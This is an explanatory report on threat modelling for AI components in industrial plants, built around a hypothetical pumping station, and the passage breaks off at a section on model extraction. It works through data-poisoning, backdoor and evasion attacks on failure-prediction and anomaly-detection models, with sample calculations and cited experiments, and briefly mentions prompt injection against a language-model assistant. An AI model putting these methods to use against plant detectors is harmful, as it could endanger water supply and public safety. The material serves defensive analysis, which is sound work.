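# Threat modelling for AI components in Industry 4.0 and smart automated systems

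## What is threat modelling, and how is an automated plant put together?

Threat modelling is a structured analysis of which parts of a system someone could attack, how they could do it, what the effect would be, and what to do about it. The practice developed in the software industry, where engineers use it to find design flaws while the design is still easy to change. Microsoft has had a written method since 1999. Factories and utilities now face similar questions because of Industry 4.0, the linking of machines, sensors, software and data analysis so that production can monitor and adjust itself. Some of the software in these plants learns its behaviour from data, and the early methods did not cover software of this kind.

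People use the term "threat modelling" loosely. Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modelling process at Microsoft, noted in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that colleagues used it both for a statement of requirements ("what's your threat model?") and for the analysis of a design. The second sense is the useful one for a plant. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, uses the term in this sense in its section *What is threat modeling?*, which defines it as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy.

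### The basic vocabulary

A hypothetical pumping station keeps a town's water mains under pressure. Its assets, meaning the things worth protecting, are the pumps, the water supply, the archive of sensor readings, and any model its owner has trained on those readings.

*The threats to our products*, a Microsoft memo by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), gives still-useful definitions of three more terms. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is an action by a malicious intruder who exploits the vulnerability. At the pumping station, false readings in the archive would be a threat. The vulnerability might be a maintenance account whose password nobody has changed since the equipment arrived. Someone who logs in with that password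 and rewrites last month's readings carries out an attack. A corroded sensor that sends the same false readings is also a threat under this definition, although there is no attacker.

Risk adds a judgement of how much a threat matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) treats risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it will occur. The guide leaves the exact function to each organisation, which may use numbers or grades such as "low" and "high". It also warns that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, because systems and threats change. This matters more for a model that is retrained every month than for a pump controller that stays unchanged for years.

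### Four questions and three methods

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work under four questions, whose wording he refined between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" in the first question because a team asked what it is building may reopen every past decision about a system when it only needs to analyse the part now changing. This advice is a little harder to follow in a plant, where a new model may be the only thing that changes but depends on sensors and controllers installed long before. "What can go wrong?" needs no security jargon, so a pump technician can answer it as well as a security analyst. The third question avoids the word "fix" because a team may also redesign the feature, accept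 the risk or transfer it to someone else. The last question began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats, and it now covers whether the work was effective and efficient. The Manifesto asks instead whether the team did a "good enough" job, a lower bar that suits organisations just starting out.

Even the first question can be hard to answer in a plant, where equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years and the drawings may be out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks operators to build and maintain a record of their systems in its guidance, *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*. According to the trade publication SecureWorld, that record should cover the components, the connections and data flows between them, and the wider network layout.

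Several methods give structure to the second question, and three of them recur in the literature on learned models.

STRIDE, from Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo, is a list of six threat types: spoofing of identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it happened), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts ask which of the six could happen to each part of a system.

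An attack tree, which Schneier (1999) described in *Attack Trees*, breaks an attacker's goal down into ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives and others are steps that must all succeed, so an analyst can work out, for example, the cheapest attack.

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a risk-centred method that UcedaVelez and Morana (2015) introduced in *Risk Centric Threat Modeling*. A University of Wisconsin course text, *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), lists its seven stages as objectives, technical scope, application decomposition, threats, vulnerabilities, attacks, and finally risk and impact.

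Teams can combine these methods. PASTA's sixth stage uses attack trees, and *Threat modelling for industrial cyber physical systems* (Jbair, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for production lines that combines STRIDE with public catalogues of known attack techniques.

### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or motor, that changes the process. The sensor then measures again. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

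The controller at the pumping station is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a fixed control program. When pressure in the main falls below the set point, the PLC speeds up the pump.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) sits above the PLC. It collects readings from scattered sites and shows them to an operator on a screen. A SCADA server might poll its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, and it passes the operator's new set points down to them, but the PLC runs the control loop itself. The readings then go into the historian, a database that stores the plant's sensor readings and events over time. The business networks sit beyond the historian, and staff use them to plan maintenance, buy parts and send email.

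Hazardous processes often have a separate safety system with its own sensors and logic, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the ordinary control system, but some modern ones exchange data with it.

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe a plant's systems, and it sorts them into levels. The descriptions below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. It calls the model "still a widely accepted framework".

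| Level | What it contains | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Pressure, vibration and temperature sensors; pump motor |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC that sets pump speed |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | SCADA server and its screen |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, production management systems | Historian; failure-prediction model |
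| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Maintenance planning; language-model assistant |

The levels also guide where to put barriers. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot contact a PLC at Level 1 directly. It also suggests a buffer network between the corporate and OT sides. Practice varies most over traffic leaving the control network, and NIST advises operators to consider making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. A stronger option is a unidirectional gateway, which lets data through in only one direction. This suits a plant that only exports readings, but a plant that also receives retrained models from outside needs a separate route for them.

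### Why safety and availability come first

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (only the right people can see the data), integrity (the data are correct) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). In an office, confidentiality and integrity usually matter most, but NIST's OT guide puts safety first, followed by integrity and availability, then confidentiality. CISA uses "safety" here to mean functional safety, the protection of people and property from harm caused by malfunctioning equipment.

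The ordering follows from what the equipment does. A leaked pressure reading rarely hurts anyone, but a pump that stops can leave a town without water, and one that runs against a closed valve can burst a pipe. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead and may not be able to reboot a machine to fix a fault. Security measures can also cause harm. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, a login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a plant it could keep an operator from stopping a runaway process.

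Confidentiality still matters, and may matter more once a plant starts to train models. CISA warns that gathering operational data in one place creates a resource that attackers could use to plan a more precise physical effect.

### How a model learns from a plant

The pumping station's failure-prediction model estimates whether a pump will fail soon. To train it, an engineer divides several years of records from the historian into examples. Each example pairs a set of readings *x* (vibration, bearing temperature, motor current) with a label *y*, which is 1 if the pump failed within the following 14 days and 0 if it did not.

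The model is a function *f*(*x*; θ) whose output is an estimated probability of failure. The symbol θ stands for its parameters, a collection of adjustable numbers. Training is a search for values of θ that make the average error over the *n* examples small:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ*)

Here *L* measures how far an estimate is from the recorded outcome. The engineer writes the training procedure, but nobody writes a rule that a certain vibration means a worn bearing. Whatever the model has learned about bearings is spread over the many numbers in θ, which is why CISA lists the difficulty of diagnosing errors among the risks of using a model. The plant's learned component therefore includes the training data and the model file as well as a program.

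Inference is the use of the trained model. The software feeds this hour's readings into the model, which produces an estimate while its parameters stay fixed. At the pumping station, an estimate above 0.8 raises an alert for the maintenance team.

A model can lose accuracy when the plant changes. If the utility fits a new type of pump, the readings may no longer resemble anything in the training data, which engineers call drift. The usual remedy is retraining, which repeats the search for θ with newer records included. This creates a retraining loop, because the model's output has helped to shape those records. If the model raises an alert and a technician replaces the bearing in time, the pump does not fail, and the historian then holds high vibration followed by 14 quiet days. Unless whoever prepares the data accounts for the repair, that example gets the label 0, and the next version of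 the model is trained to treat such vibration as harmless.

The station's other learned component is a language-model assistant, which reads equipment manuals and drafts work orders. A language model generates text in response to text, usually with some built-in randomness, so the same request can produce different drafts. The station does not retrain the assistant, but what the assistant reads during use still affects what it writes.

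### The example plant as a data flow diagram

A data flow diagram (DFD) is a common way to answer "what are we working on?". In the notation Shostack describes, a rectangle is an external entity (a person or system outside the team's control), a circle is a process, a pair of parallel lines is a data store and an arrow is a data flow. Microsoft added a dotted line for the trust boundary, a place where data or control passes between parts with different levels of privilege. The company chose DFDs because they are easy to understand and many software attacks involve data moving through a system. Its diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements.

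The pumping station's external entities are the pump (with its sensors and motor), the operator, the maintenance team and the manufacturer that writes the manuals. Its five processes are the PLC, the SCADA server, the prediction service that runs the model on site, the training job in a vendor's cloud, and the assistant. Its data stores are the historian, the model file and the manual library.

| Flow | From and to | What moves | Trust boundary |
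|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pump → PLC | Sensor readings | None |
| 2 | PLC → pump | Speed commands | None |
| 3 | PLC → SCADA server | Readings and alarms | None |
| 4 | Operator → SCADA server → PLC | Set points | Operator to control network |
| 5 | SCADA server → historian | Time-stamped readings | Control network to site network |
| 6 | Historian → training job | Monthly export of readings and repair records | Site to vendor's cloud |
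| 7 | Training job → model file | Retrained model | Vendor's cloud to site |
| 8 | Historian and model file → prediction service | Current readings; parameters | None |
| 9 | Prediction service → assistant | Failure estimates | Site network to business network |
| 10 | Manufacturer → manual library → assistant | Text of manuals | Outside party to business network |
| 11 | Assistant → maintenance team | Draft work orders | None |
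| 12 | Maintenance team → historian | Records of repairs and failures | Business network to site network |

"None" in the last column means that the two ends trust each other, so an intruder who has reached the control network may face no further check between the SCADA server and the PLC. Older OT equipment often has no encryption or password protection.

No arrow runs from the prediction service to the PLC, so a wrong estimate can reach the pump only through the maintenance team, which may service the wrong machine or leave a failing one alone. The team's records still form a loop. They go into the historian (flow 12) and out to the vendor (6), which sends back a new model (7), and the results reach the team through the prediction service and the assistant (8, 9 and 11). This loop takes about a month, while the control loop between the PLC and the pump may take less than a second. A false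 repair record in March might therefore first show up as a missing alert in April or May.

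## Why has AI become central to automation, and where does it sit in a plant?

The pumping station's PLC runs the control loop without a learned model, so the town's mains would stay under pressure even if someone switched off the station's prediction service. Much of the writing on Industry 4.0 nevertheless puts AI at the centre of modern automation. *AI-based Modeling* (Sarker, 2022), a broad survey of techniques, calls AI-based modelling "the key to build automated, intelligent, and smart systems".

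Sarker defines an automated system as one that needs less human interaction, an intelligent system as one that extracts usable knowledge from data, and a smart system as one that monitors itself, analyses the results and reports them. Industry 4.0 begins with collecting data, which AI then interprets. This role for AI is plausible because of the volume of data. A sensor that sends a reading every 5 seconds produces 17,280 readings a day, and no technician will look through them all.

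Sarker sorts AI into five kinds. His examples come mostly from healthcare, finance and online services, so most examples below come from *AI in manufacturing*, a review of European industry by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Kind of AI | What it does | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Finds patterns in data and makes recommendations | Estimating when a gearbox will need service |
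| Functional | Finds patterns in data and acts on them | Adjusting injection pressure to cut the number of rejected parts |
| Interactive | Automates communication with people | Taking voice or gesture commands on an assembly line |
| Textual | Recognises, translates or generates text | Writing technical documentation; drafting the pumping station's work orders |
| Visual | Recognises, classifies and sorts items in images | Finding defects in weld seams, castings or circuit boards |

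These kinds of AI overlap. A camera system that flags a bad weld for an inspector is both visual and analytical, and it becomes functional if it also pushes the part off the line. For a threat model, the most important difference is between recommending and acting, because it determines whether a person sees a wrong output before a machine responds to it.

A bigger difficulty is that "AI" is defined so broadly here. Sarker's techniques include IF-THEN rules written by people and expert systems that apply them. CISA's definition is also broad and includes ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program many PLCs. By that definition, the pumping station's controller is already AI, and AI has been central to automation for as long as plants have had PLCs. The claim that AI has become central is only interesting for models that learn from data, which Sarker does emphasise most.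 But he surveys what the techniques can do and does not measure what plants gain from them. One of his few factory examples, a fault detection system for dripper production, finds similar past cases and adapts their solutions.

### Why fixed rules become hard to maintain

Without a learned model, the utility could write a rule such as "if vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second, alert the maintenance team". A technician can read this rule and see why it raised an alert. Sarker points out that engineers can also add, delete or update rules one at a time.

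A threshold rule becomes hard to write when the right threshold depends on other conditions. Vibration that is normal at full speed may be a warning at half speed, and the normal level also changes with flow, water temperature and the age of the pump. If an engineer divides each of these four conditions into three bands, the rule needs 3⁴ = 81 thresholds. With ten conditions it needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049. That is too many to set and check by hand, and a new type of pump could make most of them wrong.

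A physical model is more compact. The electrical power that a pump draws is roughly

*P* = *ρgQH*/*η*

where *ρ* is the density of water, *g* is gravitational acceleration, *Q* is the flow, *H* is the height to which the pump lifts the water and *η* is the overall efficiency. At 0.05 cubic metres per second, 40 metres and an efficiency of 0.75, the pump should draw about 26 kilowatts. If the meter shows 29 kilowatts at the same flow and height, efficiency has fallen to about 0.68, which suggests wear. The equation also works under conditions that the plant has never recorded. However, it gives no date for a bearing failure, and efficiency varies with flow and from pump to pump, so someone has to keep measuring it.

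Traditional statistics can estimate such quantities from data, but CISA explains that it usually assumes the data follow certain distributions and that relationships are linear or close to it. Machine learning can handle more complex relationships, such as a temperature that matters only at high speed. The engineer supplies records instead of thresholds, and refits the model when the plant changes. This is the main technical reason for using learned models in plants with many sensors. The case is even stronger for images, since nobody can write a workable rule for what a cracked weld looks like in pixels.

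Refitting a model requires examples of failures, which are rare. A pump that fails once every five years provides only two examples in ten years of records. The OECD lists this shortage among the obstacles to predictive maintenance, along with noisy sensors and models that transfer poorly between types of equipment. A vendor that serves many stations can pool their failure records, which is one reason to train the model in the vendor's cloud even though plant data must then leave the site.

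Sarker also describes a middle option, a hybrid system in which a learning algorithm finds the rules in data and an expert system applies them. Engineers can still read the rules, at least while there are few enough of them.

### Where the models sit

CISA's December 2025 guidance maps uses of AI to the levels of the Purdue model. It lists established and potential uses together, so it shows where AI can be used in a plant but not how many plants use it.

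At Level 0, sensors and other field devices mainly supply training data. Learned models first appear at Level 1, where some modern PLCs and edge controllers (small computers close to the machinery) run lightweight models trained elsewhere. These models classify readings to detect local anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a known safe state. Load balancing and safe-state control can directly affect what the equipment does.

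Models at Level 2 analyse SCADA data for early signs of trouble and alert the operator. An anomaly detector can learn from normal operation alone, which helps because failure records are scarce. But it may flag anything unfamiliar, including a healthy pump of a new type.

Predictive maintenance belongs at Level 3 with the historian, so the pumping station's failure-prediction model sits there. Other models at this level recommend actions to operators.

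Language models and agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions through software tools) usually run at Levels 4 and 5. Businesses use them to improve workflows, possibly with data exported from the plant. Other models at these levels analyse plant and office data together, for example to detect intruders.

Models at higher levels of the plant generally have more data and more time to compute, and are further from the machinery, but models can also run close to it. CISA reports that OT vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, such as models that predict the frequency of an electricity grid, and it expects more devices with AI features that can modify control. Some of these products may need an internet connection. A utility that replaces a broken controller could therefore add a learned component at Level 1 that is missing from its data flow diagram.

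### How many plants use AI

AI use in manufacturing is growing from a low base. According to the OECD, citing Eurostat data, 7% of EU manufacturers with at least ten employees used AI in 2021 and 10.6% did in 2024. Across all sectors, the share was 13% in 2024. It reached 20% in 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail article *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), so manufacturing's share has probably risen too. Industries differ widely. About a quarter of pharmaceutical and electronics firms used AI in 2024, compared with 7% in food processing and 6% in textiles and clothing.

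These totals include manufacturers that use AI outside production, for example to generate marketing text. Only 26% of the manufacturers that used AI applied it to production processes, a category that covers predictive maintenance, quality control and autonomous robots. Since 10.6% of manufacturers used AI, about 2.8% of all manufacturers used it in production. That share was higher in oil refining (10.7%) and pharmaceuticals (7.6%).

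The OECD also breaks down use by type of technology:

| Technology | Share of EU manufacturers using it, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Text mining | 4.6% |
| Generating written or spoken language | 3.5% |
| Automating workflows or assisting decisions | 3.2% |
| Image recognition and processing | 2.7% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 2.7% |
| Autonomous robots, vehicles and drones | 1.5% |

Most of these systems come from outside the firm. About 6% of manufacturers used off-the-shelf commercial software, while fewer than 2% developed their own. So a plant's threat model will often include an AI model that the plant's engineers did not train and may be unable to inspect.

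American figures need more care because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms about AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any business function". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 19.8% of firms across all sectors in early May 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* gives about 10% for late 2025 on the narrower question. From December, on the wider question, the share was between 17% and 20%. A jump this large and sudden suggests that many firms use AI only outside production.

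Manufacturing is in the lower half of American sectors for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same national survey. The trade article *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) covers Digit Software's analysis of nearly four years of the survey's data, which found that 87% of facilities still had not adopted AI. Some of the fourfold rise may come from the survey's new wording.

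There is less evidence on results. The OECD cites a survey of 247 industrial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which estimated that consistent use of generative AI could raise profitability by up to 10.7%. The firms had realised only a small fraction of that gain. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that American firms that use AI more broadly also perform better commercially. This is a correlation across all sectors, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI. The most common uses were in sales and marketing, business strategy and IT, so the paper is weak evidence of AI's effect on production lines.

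A success rate on a specific task would be more useful to plant operators, but even a high rate can leave many failures. Suppose a general-purpose model controls a robot that packs car parts one at a time, and 96% of its attempts succeed. On a line that handles 1,000 parts per shift, workers would still have to deal with about 40 failures. That failure rate may be tolerable for packing, where a worker can pick up a dropped part, but not for a controller that has to maintain the pressure in a water main.

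### Advice and direct control

CISA distinguishes passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for approving changes, from active ones, which directly influence control. The pumping station's prediction service is passive, but it would become active if the utility allowed it to write set points to the PLC. A system that proposes a set point for the operator to accept with one click falls somewhere in between. It is formally advisory, but it works much like direct control if a busy operator accepts every proposal.

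The adoption surveys count firms, not control loops, so they allow only a rough estimate of how much control still runs on conventional logic. About 97% of EU manufacturers reported no use of AI in production processes in 2024. Conventional logic presumably ran all the control in those firms, apart from any AI that arrived unnoticed inside a vendor's device. The other 2.8% includes firms that use AI only to predict failures or inspect products, so learned models probably controlled machinery directly in well under 3% of firms. The share of industrial output could be higher, because the survey counts a refinery and a small workshop as one firm each. That share has probably grown since 2024.

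Even where a model is active, it often works through an ordinary controller. A model that tunes injection pressure can choose a new set point every few minutes, while a PLC makes adjustments many times a second to hold the pressure there. This division is useful because AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of a control loop. CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

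Sarker's claim therefore holds up better for interpreting data than for control. Learned models are becoming the main way to use sensor data that nobody has time to read, while conventional logic still controls most valves and motors. Even an advisory model can matter a great deal if the maintenance team has stopped inspecting the pumps it rates as healthy.

### Checking whether an older method would do

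CISA advises operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they pursue a newer, more complex AI system. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. Operators should also consider whether they can maintain the AI system, and what hardware and attack surface it would add.

At the pumping station, the established options are to replace bearings after a fixed number of running hours or to set an alarm at a fixed vibration level. The utility can test the alarm on past data from its own historian. If a fixed threshold would have given a week's warning of every past failure, a learned model would add little.

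The guidance includes a fictional business case for predictive maintenance on an industrial generator. The operator wants 30 days' warning of failures and aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large datasets in near-real time. For security and safety, the operator must protect the collected data in transit and in storage, log any access or changes, and keep data collection below 80% of network bandwidth. False alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

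It is a useful template because it commits the operator to measurable results before the purchase. However, the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure could cost far more. It also gives no figure for "rare" and no baseline from a simpler method. Without that baseline, a 25% cut in downtime could satisfy the operator even if a fixed maintenance schedule would have achieved the same.

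That number matters because failures are uncommon. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones. Suppose a utility has 200 pumps, of which 2 will fail in the next 14 days. A model that catches both failures and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps will raise about 12 alerts, 10 of them false. The maintenance team would inspect six pumps for every real fault. That may be worthwhile if an inspection takes ten minutes, but it may not be if the pump has to be shut down.

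## How can a learned component be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot?

The false alarms in the 200-pump example come from ordinary statistical error. An attacker can also cause errors deliberately, and with a learned component this does not require a bug in the program. The pumping station's prediction service can run exactly as programmed and still rate a failing pump as healthy if someone has changed the readings it receives or the vendor's training records.

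Conventional attacks still work on learned components. For example, someone with a stolen password can replace the model file. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as AI 100-2, leaves such attacks to older taxonomies and classifies those that exploit the way models learn from data. It sorts attacks on predictive models by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's internal structure, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

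The 2025 edition is still the latest final version. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

| Attack | Goal | Access and knowledge | Effect at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Make the model learn wrong behaviour | Ability to change some training records; knowledge of the model helps | Next month's model misses a kind of failure |
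| Backdoor | Cause an error only when a chosen trigger appears | Training records or code, then control of an input | The model passes its tests but rates a failing pump as healthy when the trigger appears |
| Evasion | Get a wrong output from a sound model | Control of some live readings, plus knowledge of the model or many queries | An alert does not appear |
| Model extraction | Copy the model | Queries and their outputs | The vendor loses a trade secret; the attacker can practise evasion elsewhere |
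| Inference of training data | Learn about the records behind the model | Queries, often with some similar data | An outsider learns about failures at this station or another customer's |
| Resource exhaustion | Slow or stop the service | Queries | Estimates or work orders arrive late |

An intruder who copies the model file from the site network immediately gains close to white-box knowledge of the model, and anyone with enough money may be able to buy the same product from the vendor. The station's assistant is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text it reads.

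### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens before or during training. Let *D* be the genuine records and *D*ₚ the records that the attacker adds or alters. The attacker's problem is to

choose *D*ₚ to maximise *A*(θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*), summed over *D* and *D*ₚ together.

The function *A* measures the attacker's success, for example as the number of failing pumps that the finished model rates as healthy. The second half is the vendor's ordinary training. Because one optimisation sits inside another, finding a good solution takes a lot of computation and may require white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues also describe label flipping, a much simpler method in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels.

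At the pumping station, label flipping could take very little effort. Suppose the station has three pumps, each of which has failed twice, and ten years of hourly records, for a total of 262,800 examples. The label is 1 for the 336 hours before each failure, which gives 2,016 positive examples. An intruder who uses a maintenance account to delete two of the six failures from the historian changes 672 labels, which is only 0.26% of the data but a third of the examples from which the model can learn to recognise an approaching failure.

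According to the taxonomy, poisoning that degrades the whole model usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a model that always answers "healthy" would be right 99.2% of the time. A better test is to count how many past failures the new model catches, using a copy of the records that the maintenance account cannot edit.

An attacker who can alter the readings but not the labels can still poison the training data, an attack the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning. Someone with access to the SCADA server could raise the recorded vibration during quiet months while the maintenance team keeps truthful repair records. The model could then learn that high vibration is harmless. Attackers can also target a subpopulation, such as every pump of one type. They need more poisoned examples for a larger group, so a rare pump type in a vendor's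 pooled data may be an easier target than a common one. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defences against the subpopulation version.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors that operators retrain on plant data to keep up with gradual changes. The attacker sends false signals from corrupted sensors during retraining so that a later attack looks normal. The researchers generated these signals in two ways and showed that the poisoning could work on both synthetic and real industrial data.

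The obvious defence is to remove suspicious records before training. One method excludes any example that lowers accuracy when added, and others look for outliers. Both are awkward for predictive maintenance because genuine failures are also outliers. The designers of one intrusion detector in the taxonomy assumed that poisoned examples make up less than 2% of the data. At the station, readings taken before real failures are only 0.8% of the data, so rarity alone cannot separate poisoned records from the records that matter most.

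A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them a false label, and the model learns to associate the two. In a 2017 demonstration, the trigger was a small patch on an image. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and live data, although someone who controls the training code can also plant one. At the pumping station, the vendor's cloud is therefore a natural place to look for this threat.

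In a plant, a backdoor's trigger could be an operating condition. An attacker might choose an unusual combination of pump speed and flow, and later produce it by changing a set point, without touching a sensor. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor unless it happened to include that combination. Most defences against backdoors come from work on image classifiers with fixed triggers, and researchers have shown that some of these defences fail on malware classifiers. They may well have the same problem with sensor data.

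### Evasion with a few sensors

Evasion leaves the trained model alone and changes its input. The attacker looks for a small change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where *f* stands for the model's decision, such as "alert" or "no alert". An attacker who has the parameters can calculate a suitable *d*. The fast gradient sign method does it in one step:

*d* = ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*))

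The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the effect of each reading on the model's error. The method moves every reading by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. If the pump is failing, this lowers the failure estimate.

A very simple model shows how little may be needed. Suppose the station's model computes a score

*z* = 1.2*v* + 0.9*t* + 0.4*c* + *b*

from vibration *v*, bearing temperature *t* and motor current *c*, each in standard deviations from its normal value, and converts the score into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A failing pump has a score of 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.88. The alert threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a score of 1.39, so the attacker has to lower the score by a little more than 0.61. With control of all three sensors, a change of about 0.25 standard deviations in each is enough. With vibration alone it takes 0.51, and with motor current alone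 it takes 1.53.

So it matters a great deal which sensors the attacker controls. The readings must also be consistent with one another. In the earlier power example, the water itself receives 19.6 kilowatts at 0.05 cubic metres per second and 40 metres. If an attacker lowers the power reading to 19 kilowatts but leaves flow and height alone, the pump appears to be more than 100% efficient, and a one-line check would catch it. A more realistic version of the problem is therefore to minimise the size of *d* subject to three conditions:

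- the decision changes from "alert" to "no alert";
- *dᵢ* = 0 for every sensor *i* outside the attacker's control;
- *x* + *d* lies in *C*, the set of readings that the plant could actually produce.

An attacker who alters live readings must also choose each false value before the next genuine one arrives.

These conditions are the main reason results on images do not transfer directly. In the standard image experiment, the attacker may change every pixel by any amount too small for a person to notice. A plant's readings include discrete states, such as an open or closed valve, and quantities linked by physical laws. Two research groups that Vassilev and colleagues cite tested methods from continuous domains on network security data and found that the methods produced infeasible examples. Many models also work on calculated features, such as an hourly average. The attacker then has to find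 raw signals that produce the desired average, which may be hard or impossible.

A camera that inspects welds is closer to the original research, but an attacker still has to put the change on a physical object. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers on road signs, designed to keep working despite changes in distance, angle and light. A factory camera usually has a fixed position and lighting, which probably makes the attacker's job easier.

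### Experiments on industrial models

The best-known test under constraints like these comes from water systems. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked detectors that learn how sensor readings normally relate to each other and raise an alarm when the readings depart from that pattern. The attacker is already interfering with the process and alters some readings to hide the interference.

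The researchers first tried the classic trick of recording normal readings and replaying them. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, this worked badly, because the replayed values didn't match the genuine ones and caused more alarms. They then tried two methods that learn the relationships between sensors. One uses full knowledge of the detector to search for changes to the readings that will hide the attack. The other works without that knowledge, using a neural network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

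On data from WADI, a water distribution testbed, changing 4 of the 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Recall is the share of real attack data that the detector flags, so the detector went from missing about a third of that data to missing almost nine-tenths. The attacks made without knowledge of the detector also worked on other types of neural network, and the team ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed. The detectors are several years old, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that checking for physical consistency does not protect a plant by itself, because an attacker can learn the same relationships as the detector.

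Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, tested attacks on failure prediction using NASA's turbofan engine data, a standard benchmark for estimating how long an engine will last. They applied the fast gradient sign method, and a version that repeats it in small steps, to three kinds of neural network. All three gave seriously wrong estimates, and inputs made for one network often caused errors in another. This is weaker evidence about real plants than the water study, because both attack methods come from image research and normally change every input. It does suggest that failure prediction is not inherently safe from such attacks.

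Defences have a poor record in this field. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and another that broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. They consider three approaches the most promising:

- Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.
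- Randomised smoothing takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input. It gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes, usually for only some of the inputs.
- Formal verification proves that no change within a given range alters the answer. It becomes too slow for large networks.

The last of these may be more practical in a plant than elsewhere, because a model with a few dozen inputs can be small. But a proof that no change below 0.2 standard deviations matters is little help if an attacker can shift a sensor reading by two. Independent measurements help because they limit which readings the attacker can change.

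A black-box attacker has to experiment by querying the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods. This takes very little time against an online service. If the station's prediction service runs once an hour and the attacker can only alter live readings, 1,000 queries take about six weeks. The attacker could avoid the wait by developing the attack on a substitute model, since attacks often transfer between models. This is one reason to worry when a vendor supplies the same model to many stations.

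Real attackers may use simpler methods than these. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, using methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In a plant, an insider might similarly move a vibration sensor to a stiffer part of the pump housing.

### Copying the model and learning about its data

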